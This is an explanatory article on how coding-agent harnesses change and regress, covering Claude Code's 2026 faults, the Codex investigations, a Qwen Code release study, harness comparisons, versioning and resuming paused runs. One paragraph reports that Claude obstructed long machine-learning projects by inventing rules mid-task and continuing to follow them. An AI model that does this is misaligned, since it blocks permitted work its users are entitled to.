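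The dates help explain why the three changes looked like one general decline. The lower effort and the clearing bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Only the clearing bug remained for the next three days, and by Anthropic's dates none of the three changes was in effect from 10 to 16 April, though individual subscribers may still have been on medium effort. The length limits came next. Within each period, a user's experience depended on the model, the chosen effort and the length of their breaks, so two people with the same version could disagree about whether it had got worse. Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

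Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, provides some outside evidence of a decline. It found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first and was reasoning less deeply. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for the three causes Anthropic gave. But a weaker model could produce the same symptoms, so the analysis is better evidence that Claude's behaviour changed than that Anthropic found the right causes.

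### What Anthropic promised, and what followed

Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on 23 April and announced changes to its own practice.

| Undertaking | What it would have helped with |
|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version | The clearing bug, though the display change hid it there too |
| The automated reviewer gets access to more repositories | The clearing bug |
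| Every system prompt change goes through broad evaluations on each model, with continued ablations | The length limits |
| New tools make prompt changes easier to audit, and instructions meant for one model apply only to that model | The length limits, which also affected two older models |
| Any change that might lower quality gets a trial period, broader evaluations and a gradual release | The effort setting and the length limits |
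| Staff explain product decisions on X and GitHub | Complaints about unexplained changes |

Long pauses in sessions triggered the bug, but none of these commitments specifically covers testing for them. The trial periods would have applied to the clearing only if someone had recognised it as a risk to quality.

There is little public evidence that Anthropic kept these promises, partly because most of them concern internal practice. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 further releases between 20 April and 18 September 2026, or roughly six a week. That pace is compatible with gradual rollouts, but the changelog doesn't show which users received a change first or which evaluations Anthropic ran before releasing it.

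Some later safeguards address related problems. Claude Code now usually asks for confirmation before a user switches model or effort level in a way that would waste a warm cache. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, for accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API also rejects a request to Fable 5.1, a newer model, by default if the harness has changed earlier parts of the conversation. This check would not have stopped the March bug, because it exempts reasoning that the API clears at the harness's request.

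The closest later incidents were of a different kind. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly restricted some requests about language-model research when it launched Fable 5. It withdrew the restrictions on 10 June, after two days, and admitted that it should have told users. The restrictions were deliberate, but users again had to infer the change from the results. In November, users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Anthropic attributed part of the problem to excessive caution in the model, which invents rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. This too is the company's own diagnosis. Faults in context management also do the most damage in long sessions, and outsiders can't easily distinguish their effects from those of an overcautious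 model.

### Two earlier investigations

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published a similar explanation of faults in model serving, the hardware and software that run the model itself. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug could make the system discard the most probable next token. No harness change would have fixed these errors, but they were about as hard to detect as the 2026 faults because they overlapped, users gave contradictory reports, and the evaluations missed the decline. Anthropic promised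 to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. Evaluations that call the model directly would still have missed the 2026 faults, because those arose in the harness.

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of OpenAI's gpt-5-codex model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results declined as the harness compacted a conversation repeatedly. A bug in how the system restricted the model's output made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team moved all staff to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. It also evaluated every version of the command-line harness from 0.40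 onwards and reported no regression, but Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes one. Since version 0.43, released on 1 October, Codex had been starting other programs with environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) that differed from those in the user's shell. Some of those programs then fell back to other behaviour without an error message. According to Fitch, the fault appeared only in release builds and only on machines with certain settings, which may explain why the evaluations did not detect it. He reported it on 8 January 2026, more than three months after it shipped, and lists a fix in version 0.80.

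## Do newer harness releases make an agent better?

Anthropic's three changes each made Claude Code worse for a few weeks. Such regressions would matter less if most releases improved a harness, because users who kept updating would still benefit overall. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether newer releases perform better by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming harness, with the same model on the same tasks. Later releases used far more tokens but did not solve significantly more tasks.

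### How often harnesses change

The researchers first counted GitHub releases from March 2025 to February 2026 for five open-source harnesses and two older developer tools, VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) and GitHub CLI (a command-line program for working with GitHub).

| Project | Releases | Releases per week | Commits per day | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 716 | 18.0 | 34.2 | 13.3 |
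| Codex | 518 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 330 | 10.3 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen Code | 288 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 13.8 |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| VS Code | 40 | 0.8 | 47.9 | 421.4 |
| GitHub CLI | 33 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 52.2 |

VS Code's developers make more commits (recorded changes to the code) per day than any of the harness teams, but they put about 420 into each release, compared with 7 to 14 for the harnesses. The harness teams therefore stand out mainly for how soon they release each change. Most of these programs also install updates automatically or press users to accept them, so people can end up on a new version without choosing it.

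The weekly release rates probably include nightly builds, which are automatic test versions that most users never install. The study counts 288 Qwen Code releases in 201 days but describes only 44 stable versions: the 35 it tested, one it left out because of a bug, and eight too old for the experiment. That makes about 1.5 stable releases a week, roughly twice VS Code's rate. The rates for the other harnesses may be inflated too, but the study gives no way to check.

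### Thirty-five releases with one model

The researchers ran Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on their own server, so no provider could change it partway through. They sampled 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. Of the 50, an engineer should be able to fix 20 within 15 minutes, 25 in 15 minutes to an hour, and 5 in one to four hours. Each release attempted every sampled task twice, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs.

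Across 35 releases, the resolve rate (the share of tasks for which the agent's patch passes the task's tests) averaged 30.5%. It ranged from 23% to 39% with no clear trend, and one of the earliest versions, 0.0.14, reached 39%. The rank correlation between release order and resolve rate was 0.21. It would be 1 if every release beat the one before it, and about 0 if order made no difference. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 23% of the time (p = 0.23).

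Token use rose over time, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (p < 0.0001). The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%. The rise was uneven. Usage fell to 170,000 by version 0.1.2, after developers fixed a compaction bug that had let the context keep growing, and later more than doubled with version 0.3.0 alone.

The researchers give two reasons for the overall rise. The text sent in the first call grew by about 8%, and newer releases took 18% more turns. Because the harness resends the history on every turn, the total grows faster than the number of turns. But if each turn still added the same amount of text, 18% more turns would increase the total by at most about 39% (1.18² = 1.39). The rest of the increase must come from something else, such as longer tool results or a few very long runs.

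Failed attempts used 698,000 tokens on average, and successful ones used 259,000. A release can therefore raise average token use just by letting attempts that would fail anyway run longer. A 71% increase in tokens probably raises the bill by less than 71%, although the researchers treat the two as proportional. Most of the extra tokens are probably repeated history, and providers charge less for input they have cached.

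### Two expensive updates

Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4. Both solved 26% of the tasks, but average token use rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6 per task. Version 0.1.5 contained six merged pull requests. One rewrote the tools for finding files and searching their contents, and another changed how the harness formats tool results for the model.

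Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, average token use rose from 259,000 to 599,600, or 131%, while the resolve rate went from 26% to 33%. The largest of the pull requests added 14,550 lines and restructured how the program streams its input and output. Another added support for several languages to the interface and the system prompt. (A later passage in the study gives the two increases as 139% and 182%, which don't match these token counts.)

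The two increases in token use look different per tool call. In version 0.1.5, tokens per tool call stayed near 30,000, so the increase came mostly from the agent taking more steps. In version 0.3.0, they roughly doubled, from 28,000 to 57,000, so either each step carried much more text or the harness had begun to count tokens differently. The second explanation is worth checking because the researchers took their token counts from Qwen Code's own logs, and this release changed the program's output formats. Token counts from the model server would show which explanation is right.

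All the changes in both releases passed the project's automated checks. Qwen Code has more than 300 unit tests, plus integration and end-to-end tests, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found none that ran the agent on a benchmark or set a limit on tokens per task. They didn't test the pull requests separately, so the search tools and the result format are only the most likely causes of the increase in version 0.1.5.

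Whether version 0.3.0 was a regression depends on what the user values. Dividing tokens per task by the resolve rate gives about 1.0 million tokens per solved task before the update and 1.8 million after. Some users would accept the higher token use to solve seven more tasks in every hundred, if the gain was real.

### How much of the variation is chance?

The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this as confirmation that the ups and downs between releases come from the harness. They also found no significant difference between the first and second sets of runs, but that test only checks whether one set was systematically better, not how much a single release's resolve rate varies by chance.

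The 12.3% of cases in which the two attempts disagreed can be used to estimate that variation. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, two independent attempts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of one attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), exactly half of that, so the average variance is 0.123 / 2 = 0.0615. Each release made 100 attempts. The standard error of its resolve rate, which is the typical size of the chance error, is therefore

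√(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

If all 35 releases were equally good, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 4.2 standard errors, or just over 10 points. The actual gap was 16 points, which chance alone would produce well under 1% of the time, so some releases probably differed. However, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the model server ran slowly while the researchers tested one release, many of its attempts could have hit the 600-second limit, and chance would cause larger differences than calculated.

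For a single update, the same figures give a standard error of √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5 points, for the difference between two releases. The researchers call the step from version 0.5.0 to 0.5.1, when the resolve rate rose from 27% to 34%, the largest improvement in their data, though the step to version 0.3.0 was just as large. They suggest that a five-line correction to the default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its next token, may have improved the model's reasoning.

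A 7-point rise is two standard errors, which is borderline for a comparison chosen in advance. But the researchers picked it out of 34 successive steps, and at least one of that many would show such a rise by luck about half the time. The starting figure is also uncertain, because the study elsewhere gives the resolve rate of version 0.5.0 as 32.5%, which would reduce the improvement to 1.5 points.

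The study found no significant overall trend, which rules out a large, steady gain with this model on these tasks but not a small gain or loss. Even if chance were the only source of scatter, a study of this size would usually detect a gradual improvement only if it reached about 4 points over the whole series. The actual scatter was wider, so the study could also have missed a somewhat larger improvement.

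### Which changes are to blame?

The researchers also compared 22 characteristics of each release with its results to see which kinds of development work went with better or worse releases. They concluded that adding features was the only thing that raised the resolve rate, and that it also increased token use. The correlation between the resolve rate and the share of changed code that belonged to new features was 0.44.

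That conclusion is too strong. In a test of 22 characteristics, a few will look significant by chance. The researchers state that they corrected for this, but the p-values for these correlations match the uncorrected values, and the one for features (0.0075) just misses the corrected threshold. The relationship also nearly disappears when they compare changes from one release to the next (0.16, p = 0.37). The ratio of bug reports to feature requests has the strongest correlation with the resolve rate (0.55), but filing more bug reports is unlikely to improve an agent. The ratio and the resolve rate may both reflect how old or popular the project was.

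In the last part of the analysis, the researchers divide the harness into ten components and examine which are risky to change. The high-risk components, according to their summary, include context management and the model-provider layer, which translates requests and replies between the harness and the model. Yet their strongest result for the provider layer is favourable. Releases in which developers mostly added code there, instead of deleting it, tended to use fewer tokens (0.49).

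The warning comes from a separate comparison of consecutive releases, in which a higher ratio of added to deleted lines went with a lower resolve rate (−0.34, p = 0.049). Both results could be true, since one concerns cost and the other success. The researchers interpret them as a long-term benefit with a short-term risk, and they advise against large changes to the layer in a single release. But the ratio doesn't measure the size of a change.

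The tables also show signs of a mistake in interpretation, because each gives the same kind of correlation two opposite readings, at most one of which can be right. In one table, a positive correlation with token efficiency counts as good for the provider layer but bad for the user interface. In the other, a negative correlation with effectiveness counts as a decline for the provider layer but an improvement for the interface.

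A more basic problem is the number of comparisons. Ten components, nine measures and three outcomes allow up to 270 combinations in each of the two analyses. At a threshold of 0.05, about 13 of 270 would pass by chance, and the tables list only five in one analysis and six in the other. Here too, the p-values appear to be uncorrected. The researchers illustrate the risk with version 0.5.0, which has conflicting resolve rates and whose token use appears as both 450,000 and 561,000. The Qwen Code data add little to the case for testing the provider layer carefully, but developers still have good reason to do so because the corresponding layer had the most bugs in the framework study by Zhang, Zhang and Tan.

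### Would other harnesses show the same pattern?

The study tested only one harness, Qwen Code, with a model that was modest for 2026. The model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. A stronger model might handle a long prompt or use new features better. The benchmark also covers only part of what Qwen Code's developers work on. Translating the interface or tightening security can improve a release for users without helping the agent fix more bugs in Python projects.

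A small test of Claude Code provides some independent evidence with a much stronger model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which would take a human engineer an hour or more. The model solved 34 tasks with a Claude Code release from September 2025, and 36, 35 and 35 in three runs with a release about a year newer. The older release cost 44% as much per task as the newer one.

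One run on 45 tasks can't rule out a moderate improvement. The difference in cost is easier to explain, because the old release left extended thinking (the model's written reasoning) off by default. Changing that default may have raised the cost more than the rest of the year's development did, and a user who turned the setting off might avoid much of the increase.

Liu and Han also removed tools from the newer release. Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 tasks without the file-editing tools and 34 without the shell. For this model, the shell and the editing tools seem largely interchangeable.

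### Replacing the whole harness

Even if individual releases make little difference to success, switching to a different harness might make a large one. Three studies from 2026 tested this while keeping the model fixed. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a shell. They also repeated many runs unchanged to measure ordinary variation.

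*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI with deepagents, a harness that works with models from several providers. It used private or newly published tasks to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on command-line tasks, once each.

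| Study | Tasks per comparison | Difference in success between harnesses | Difference in cost or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 45 or up to 445 | No consistent leader; mostly within 5 points on the larger set | From 3% to 4 times per task |
| Arjmandi | 80 | 1.25 points, in opposite directions for the two models | 1.2 to 1.6 times per solved task |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 0 to 8 points | About 40 times the tokens per solved task (doubtful) |

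Liu and Han's study is the most informative of the three because it includes repeated runs. On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For ordinary bug fixes, Claude Code, an elaborate commercial product, had no clear advantage over mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool.

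Their results also show that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Arjmandi's estimates are less precise. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness solved 48.8% of the tasks and deepagents solved 50.0%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's harness. The average may also combine opposite effects, since Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on repository tasks and 24 points better on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a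 new test.

A harness can suit a particular model poorly even when the average differences between harnesses are small. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on Liu and Han's larger task set was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses. One likely reason is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply gets cut off, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed.

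Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also found opposite effects in 570 cases. DeepSeek's model had a success rate 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's own harness than in Inspect, while GLM's was 6.8 points lower in the harness associated with its model family than in Inspect.

### Why costs differ more than success

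The average cost per task in Liu and Han's study depended heavily on the model. Costs are in Chinese yuan, except those for Claude Opus 5.5, which are in US dollars.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
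| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The number of tokens depends on the fixed text sent on every turn, the history the harness keeps, and the number of turns. The system prompt and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent the most text per turn and cost the most. Over two runs, it succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code cost about three times as much as OpenCode per solved task.

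However, an agent with a short prompt can still be expensive to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 turns to Claude Code's 104, and its growing history made it the most expensive of the three. Developers who shorten a prompt should therefore measure token use over whole runs, because the model may need more turns to do the same work.

The same increase in tokens could also cost Qwen Code users very different amounts, depending on what their provider charges for cached input. One provider in the study charged 29% of the full price for cached tokens and another charged 3%. When Liu and Han swapped those prices, the order of the harnesses stayed the same, but the size of the gap between them changed.

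The other two cost comparisons are less reliable. Arjmandi estimates that deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. These figures correct an earlier version of the study, which miscounted cached tokens. Another 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage record. Depending on which harness those runs used, the true ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

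The 40-fold difference reported by Vats and Golev probably reflects how Goose counts tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose recorded 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 24 of 50 tasks, with an average of 18 turns per task. That works out at

28,142 × 24 / (50 × 18) ≈ 750 tokens per turn.

This is less than the 1,382 tokens that mini-SWE-agent, which has a very short prompt, sent in its first call in Liu and Han's study. Goose had a longer shared prompt and also had to send its history, so its count almost certainly omits some tokens. The same calculation gives about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode, which is plausible. The two harnesses may still differ in cost, but these data can't show by how much.

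### When the harness makes a large difference

Most of the tasks in these comparisons fit easily in the model's context window. When a task doesn't fit, the harness has to decide what the model keeps, and its design can matter far more. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness with a context limit of 20,480 tokens. One sent the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second configuration solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first.

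That is a gain of 17 points, and the same configuration also helped three other models. The limit was unusually tight. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions alone would have used about four-fifths of it. Still, a model with a much larger limit can end up in the same position when a long task builds up enough history.

Lewis did not compare an old release with a new one, but an ordinary update can change context management in the same way. A test on short bug fixes could miss whether such a change helps or hurts. A team that changes how its harness shortens or keeps history needs some test tasks long enough to fill the context.

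## What has to be versioned, and what breaks on an upgrade?

After their experiment with Qwen Code, Ben Sghaier and colleagues advise researchers to report the harness version as well as the model. For most agents that isn't enough, because two people's agents can behave quite differently on the same version.

The Codex command-line tool reads settings from a project file, then a named profile, then the command that starts it, with each source overriding the one before (Vaughan, 2026, *The GPT-5.6 Migration Playbook*). Two developers with the same release can therefore get different models and reasoning effort on the same bug. If neither specifies a model, Codex uses a default (OpenAI, *Codex Models*).

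### A manifest for one run

A version manifest records every component and setting that determines how an agent behaves in a run. Here is an invented one for the bug-fixing agent:

```yaml
harness:          {version: 1.4.2, commit: 9f3c1ab, libraries: sha256:5d20...}
system_prompt:    {template: sha256:41d0..., project_rules: sha256:e93b...}
tool_schemas:     sha256:c7e9...
model:            {requested: gpt-5.6, served: gpt-5.6-sol}
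reasoning_effort: medium
sampling:         {temperature: provider default}
api_options:      {sign_in: api_key, service_tier: default, cache: 12h}
feature_flags:    {trim_old_results: true}
remote_config:    {revision: 318, fetched: 2026-11-20T09:14Z}
tool_servers:     {issue_tracker: {version: 2.3.0, tools: sha256:0be2...}}
sandbox_image:    sha256:88fa...
```

The strings that begin with `sha256` are hashes, short fingerprints of a text or file that change if even one character in it changes. Every field can change while the harness stays at version 1.4.2.

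| Field | How it can change without a harness release |
|---|---|
| Harness commit | The commit stays the same, but the installer picks newer versions of the libraries the harness uses |
| System prompt | The harness inserts a project's own instructions or loads text from a server |
| Tool schemas (the tool definitions) | A plugin or setting adds, removes or rewords a tool |
| Model identifier | The provider connects the same name to another model |
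| Reasoning effort | The harness sends no value, and the provider's default changes |
| Sampling defaults | The provider changes a default or stops accepting the setting |
| Provider API options | An administrator changes the account's settings |
| Feature flags | The developers switch a feature on for some users |
| Remote configuration | The harness downloads new settings when it starts |
| External tool servers | Whoever runs the server updates it |
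| Sandbox image (the system in which commands run) | The image's name now refers to a newer build |

Library versions often cause problems. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes 23.53% of the technical obstacles in developers' discussions to version dependencies. For example, LangChain builds failed when Pydantic, a library for checking data, moved from version 1 to version 2. The percentage is rough. GPT-4 summarised the 8,710 discussions, the researchers checked 500 of the summaries by hand, and the same passage also gives the share as over 25%. A simple remedy is available, since the manifest can include a hash of the lockfile, which lists the exact version of every installed library.

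It is better to hash a prompt's fixed template and the project's instructions separately than to hash only the finished prompt. If the harness inserts today's date or the name of the current folder, the hash of the finished prompt changes on almost every run, so developers can't use it to detect edits. It is also better to store the texts themselves, because developers can't work out from a hash what changed. Some developers have kept their prompts on OpenAI's servers, outside the harness's code. OpenAI scheduled that feature to end on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the prompts into their applications, where edits appear in the code's history.

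A model's name may not be enough to identify the exact model a harness used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, and neither name contains a date, unlike the older `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. If OpenAI changed the model behind an undated name, manifests from before and after the change would look identical.

Google has gone further and redirected specific model names to different models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October its Gemini API has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon was released on 13 October. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced that from 15 December, about nine weeks after the release, it would route requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon and charge Carbon's prices. Google noted that the two models share an API format, so existing programs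 keep working. A harness developer who sees no error has no reason to repeat any tests, even though the model has changed. The manifest therefore has separate entries for the model the harness requested and the one named in the API's reply.

Provider settings can also affect a harness's own calculations. In December 2025, Google renamed a field in one of its newer APIs from `total_reasoning_tokens` to `total_thought_tokens`. A harness that treated a missing field as zero would have kept running but undercounted tokens. In July 2026, Google deprecated `temperature` and two related sampling settings, so harnesses that rely on them will eventually have to stop using them. Account settings are even harder to find from the code. OpenAI has let organisations restrict which service tiers their projects may use since 21 October 2026, according to its changelog.

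Feature flags allow many configurations under one version number. Sixty independent on/off flags, fewer than the Codex team removed in 2025, allow 2⁶⁰ configurations, or about a billion billion. Most would behave alike, but a bug may occur in a configuration the developer doesn't have, as with Anthropic's clearing bug.

External tool servers usually connect through MCP. In the 2025 versions of its specification, the harness proposes a protocol version when it connects, the server accepts it or offers another, and the harness disconnects if it can't use that one. The agreement covers only the format of messages. A server can rename a tool or rewrite the description that the model reads without changing the protocol version. It can also notify the harness mid-session that its tool list has changed, and the harness can then fetch the new list. Because the agent's tools may change between turns,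 the harness has to add an entry to the manifest whenever a field changes, not just at the start.

Two runs with identical manifests can still turn out differently, but when an agent gets worse, comparing manifests helps narrow down what to test. If the good and bad runs differ only in `remote_config`, engineers can test that one field instead of all eleven.

### Semantic Versioning and a one-line prompt edit

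Many software projects use Semantic Versioning, a convention that turns the version number into a statement about compatibility. SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* first requires developers to declare a public API, meaning the functions, settings and formats that other software may rely on. In a version number such as 1.4.2, they then raise

- the 1 (major) for a change that breaks the public API,
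- the 4 (minor) for a compatible addition,
- the 2 (patch) for a compatible bug fix.

Someone who depends on a feature introduced in 1.4.0 can then accept any version from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0.

Suppose a developer adds one line to the system prompt, such as Anthropic's limit on text between tool calls, and leaves every command, setting, tool and output format the same. Under SemVer, this probably fits best as a minor release, which is permitted for substantial improvements to private code. It isn't a major change, because it breaks nothing in the public API. It isn't obviously a patch either, because SemVer defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects incorrect behaviour, and wordiness isn't really incorrect. Whether the developer releases it as a minor version or a patch, everyone who accepts versions below 2.0.0 will receive the edit, and they won't be able to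 tell from the version number that the agent may now solve fewer tasks.

If the developer declared the prompt part of the public API, nearly every release would be a major one, because any change of wording might affect someone, and the version number would stop being informative. SemVer also advises developers to use their judgement, and suggests a major release even for a bug fix if it would drastically affect many users. Developers can only follow that advice if they know the effect before release, and Anthropic's pre-release tests missed it.

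Other SemVer rules also fit agents badly. SemVer forbids changing the contents of a released version, but a harness that downloads its prompt at startup can follow this rule while its behaviour changes daily, because the package stays the same. SemVer also treats a dependency update as compatible if it doesn't affect the public API, so replacing the model, an agent's most important dependency, would not require a major release.

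SemVer allows anything to change at any time before version 1.0.0. Codex's command-line harness was at 0.146.0 in late July 2026, and the Qwen Code release that more than doubled token use was 0.3.0. Wang and colleagues describe AutoGen's rewrite between 0.2 and 0.4 as completely incompatible, but it broke no SemVer rule.

### What a harness could promise instead

SemVer still works for the parts of a harness that other programs use directly, such as its commands, settings, output format and saved-run format. Developers could also treat the harness's invariants as part of the public API. A release that let runs exceed a previously enforced limit would then count as major, even if no function had changed.

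Harness maintainers can't sensibly promise that an agent will perform as well as before, because they don't control the model and can't measure small losses exactly. They could promise to measure performance and publish the results. For example, they might report in a release note that, with a named model on a named set of tasks, version 1.5 used 10% more tokens than 1.4 and its solve rate changed by between -4 and +3 percentage points. A user who pays for tokens could then decide to delay upgrading.

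An easier option, which would take developers very little work, is a separate behaviour number that goes up whenever the prompt, a tool description or a default setting changes. SemVer allows extra labels after a plus sign, as in `1.4.3+behaviour.12`, but requires software to ignore them when deciding which of two versions is newer. People could therefore see the change in the label, but it would not hold back an automatic update. Users would probably benefit from such a label, since the release notes for Claude Code omitted the length limits.

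### A run that starts on version 1 and resumes on version 2

An agent may wait overnight for a person to approve an edit, and its harness may update in the meantime. The new version then has to continue a run that the old version started.

Google's API provides a realistic set of changes. On 17 September 2026, it replaced a preview version of its Antigravity agent, a general-purpose agent that developers can call from their own programs. The old version was due to shut down on 5 October, 18 days later. Developers who ran the agent on Google's machines and read only its text output had to change one name. Those who ran its tools themselves faced new tool names and arguments:

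| Task | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | `write_file(path, content)` | `write_to_file(TargetFile, CodeContent, Overwrite, Description)` |
| Edit a file | `write_file(path, content)`, which rewrites the whole file | `replace_file_content(TargetFile, StartLine, EndLine, TargetContent, ReplacementContent)` |
| Read a file | `read_file(path, offset, limit)`, with positions in bytes | `view_file(AbsolutePath, StartLine, EndLine, ContentOffset)` |
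| Run a command | `code_execution(command, timeout_seconds)` | Unchanged |

Suppose that a small harness makes the same changes between its own versions 1 and 2. Under version 1, the agent has run the failing tests, read `auth.ts` and requested a `write_file` call with the corrected file. The run has a budget of 100 cents. The harness saves its state and waits for approval:

```json
{"schema": 1, "spent": 60, "turns": 3,
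 "pending": {"tool": "write_file", "path": "auth.ts", "content": "..."}}
```

The user approves the edit the next morning, after the harness has updated itself to version 2.

The stored numbers may go wrong first. If version 2 stores spending in dollars as `spent_usd` and fills a missing field with zero, a run that has already spent 60 cents of its $1 budget gets the full budget again and can spend about $1.60 in total. If the developers kept the name `spent` and changed only the unit, 60 cents becomes 60 dollars and the run stops at once.

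The pending call is also a problem because version 2 has no tool called `write_file` and will reject it. The model may then request the same edit under the new name, but the user approved the old call, so the harness should ask for approval again. The history also still contains calls to `write_file` and `read_file`, while the tool definitions list only the new names. The model might imitate its earlier calls and waste turns on rejected requests. Measuring how often that happens would require runs with a live model.

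LangGraph saves a run's state in checkpoints, and its documentation describes similar limits. Developers can change most of a workflow while a run is paused, but they can't rename or remove the step the run is about to enter. If they rename a field of the state, existing runs lose the value stored in it.

### When replay takes a different branch

Checkpoints store the state itself. Durable-execution systems such as Temporal, which keep long-running programs going through crashes and restarts, instead store a log of finished steps. To resume, the system runs the program again from the beginning. When the program reaches a logged step, the system returns the recorded result instead of repeating the model call or edit. The program soon reaches the point where it stopped and continues from there.

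This works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order. Suppose that version 1 edits the file and runs the tests, and that version 2 tidies the file's layout in between:

```python
step("edit")
step("format")       # new in version 2
step("run_tests")
```

A run that already tested its edit under version 1 has `edit` and `run_tests` in its log. When version 2 replays the log, it requests `format` second, but the second entry is `run_tests`. Temporal detects the mismatch and reports an error. A simpler, home-made log that looked up results by position would return the test output to code that expects a formatted file, and the damage might not appear until much later.

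Changes to the harness's own code cause this problem, even small ones, such as adding a compaction step or swapping the order of two tool calls. Model output doesn't cause it, because the system replays the recorded replies.

### Finishing, branching or migrating

The simplest remedy is to finish old runs on the old version. Developers keep version 1 running, send only new runs to version 2, and shut version 1 down when its last run ends. This is hard to get wrong and suits runs that last for hours. But it leaves any security hole in version 1 open until the last run ends, and it fails if version 1 depends on a service that becomes unavailable before then. For example, a run that waited three weeks for approval would not have finished before the old Antigravity agent became unavailable.

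Alternatively, version 2 can contain both branches and choose between them with a marker in the log:

```python
step("edit")
if uses_change("format-after-edit"):
    step("format")
step("run_tests")
```

When a new run reaches this line, `uses_change` writes a marker to the log and returns true. When the system replays an old run whose log has no marker at this point, `uses_change` returns false, so the old run skips the formatting as version 1 did. Temporal calls this technique patching. It lets one program handle both old and new runs, but every marker adds another path to test, and the developers can't delete the old branch until no run needs it.

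The remaining option is to migrate the saved state to the new format. This takes a few lines of code for spending and the schema number. The pending `write_file` call could become a `write_to_file` call with `Overwrite` on, but somebody would have to supply the `Description`, because the model never wrote one.

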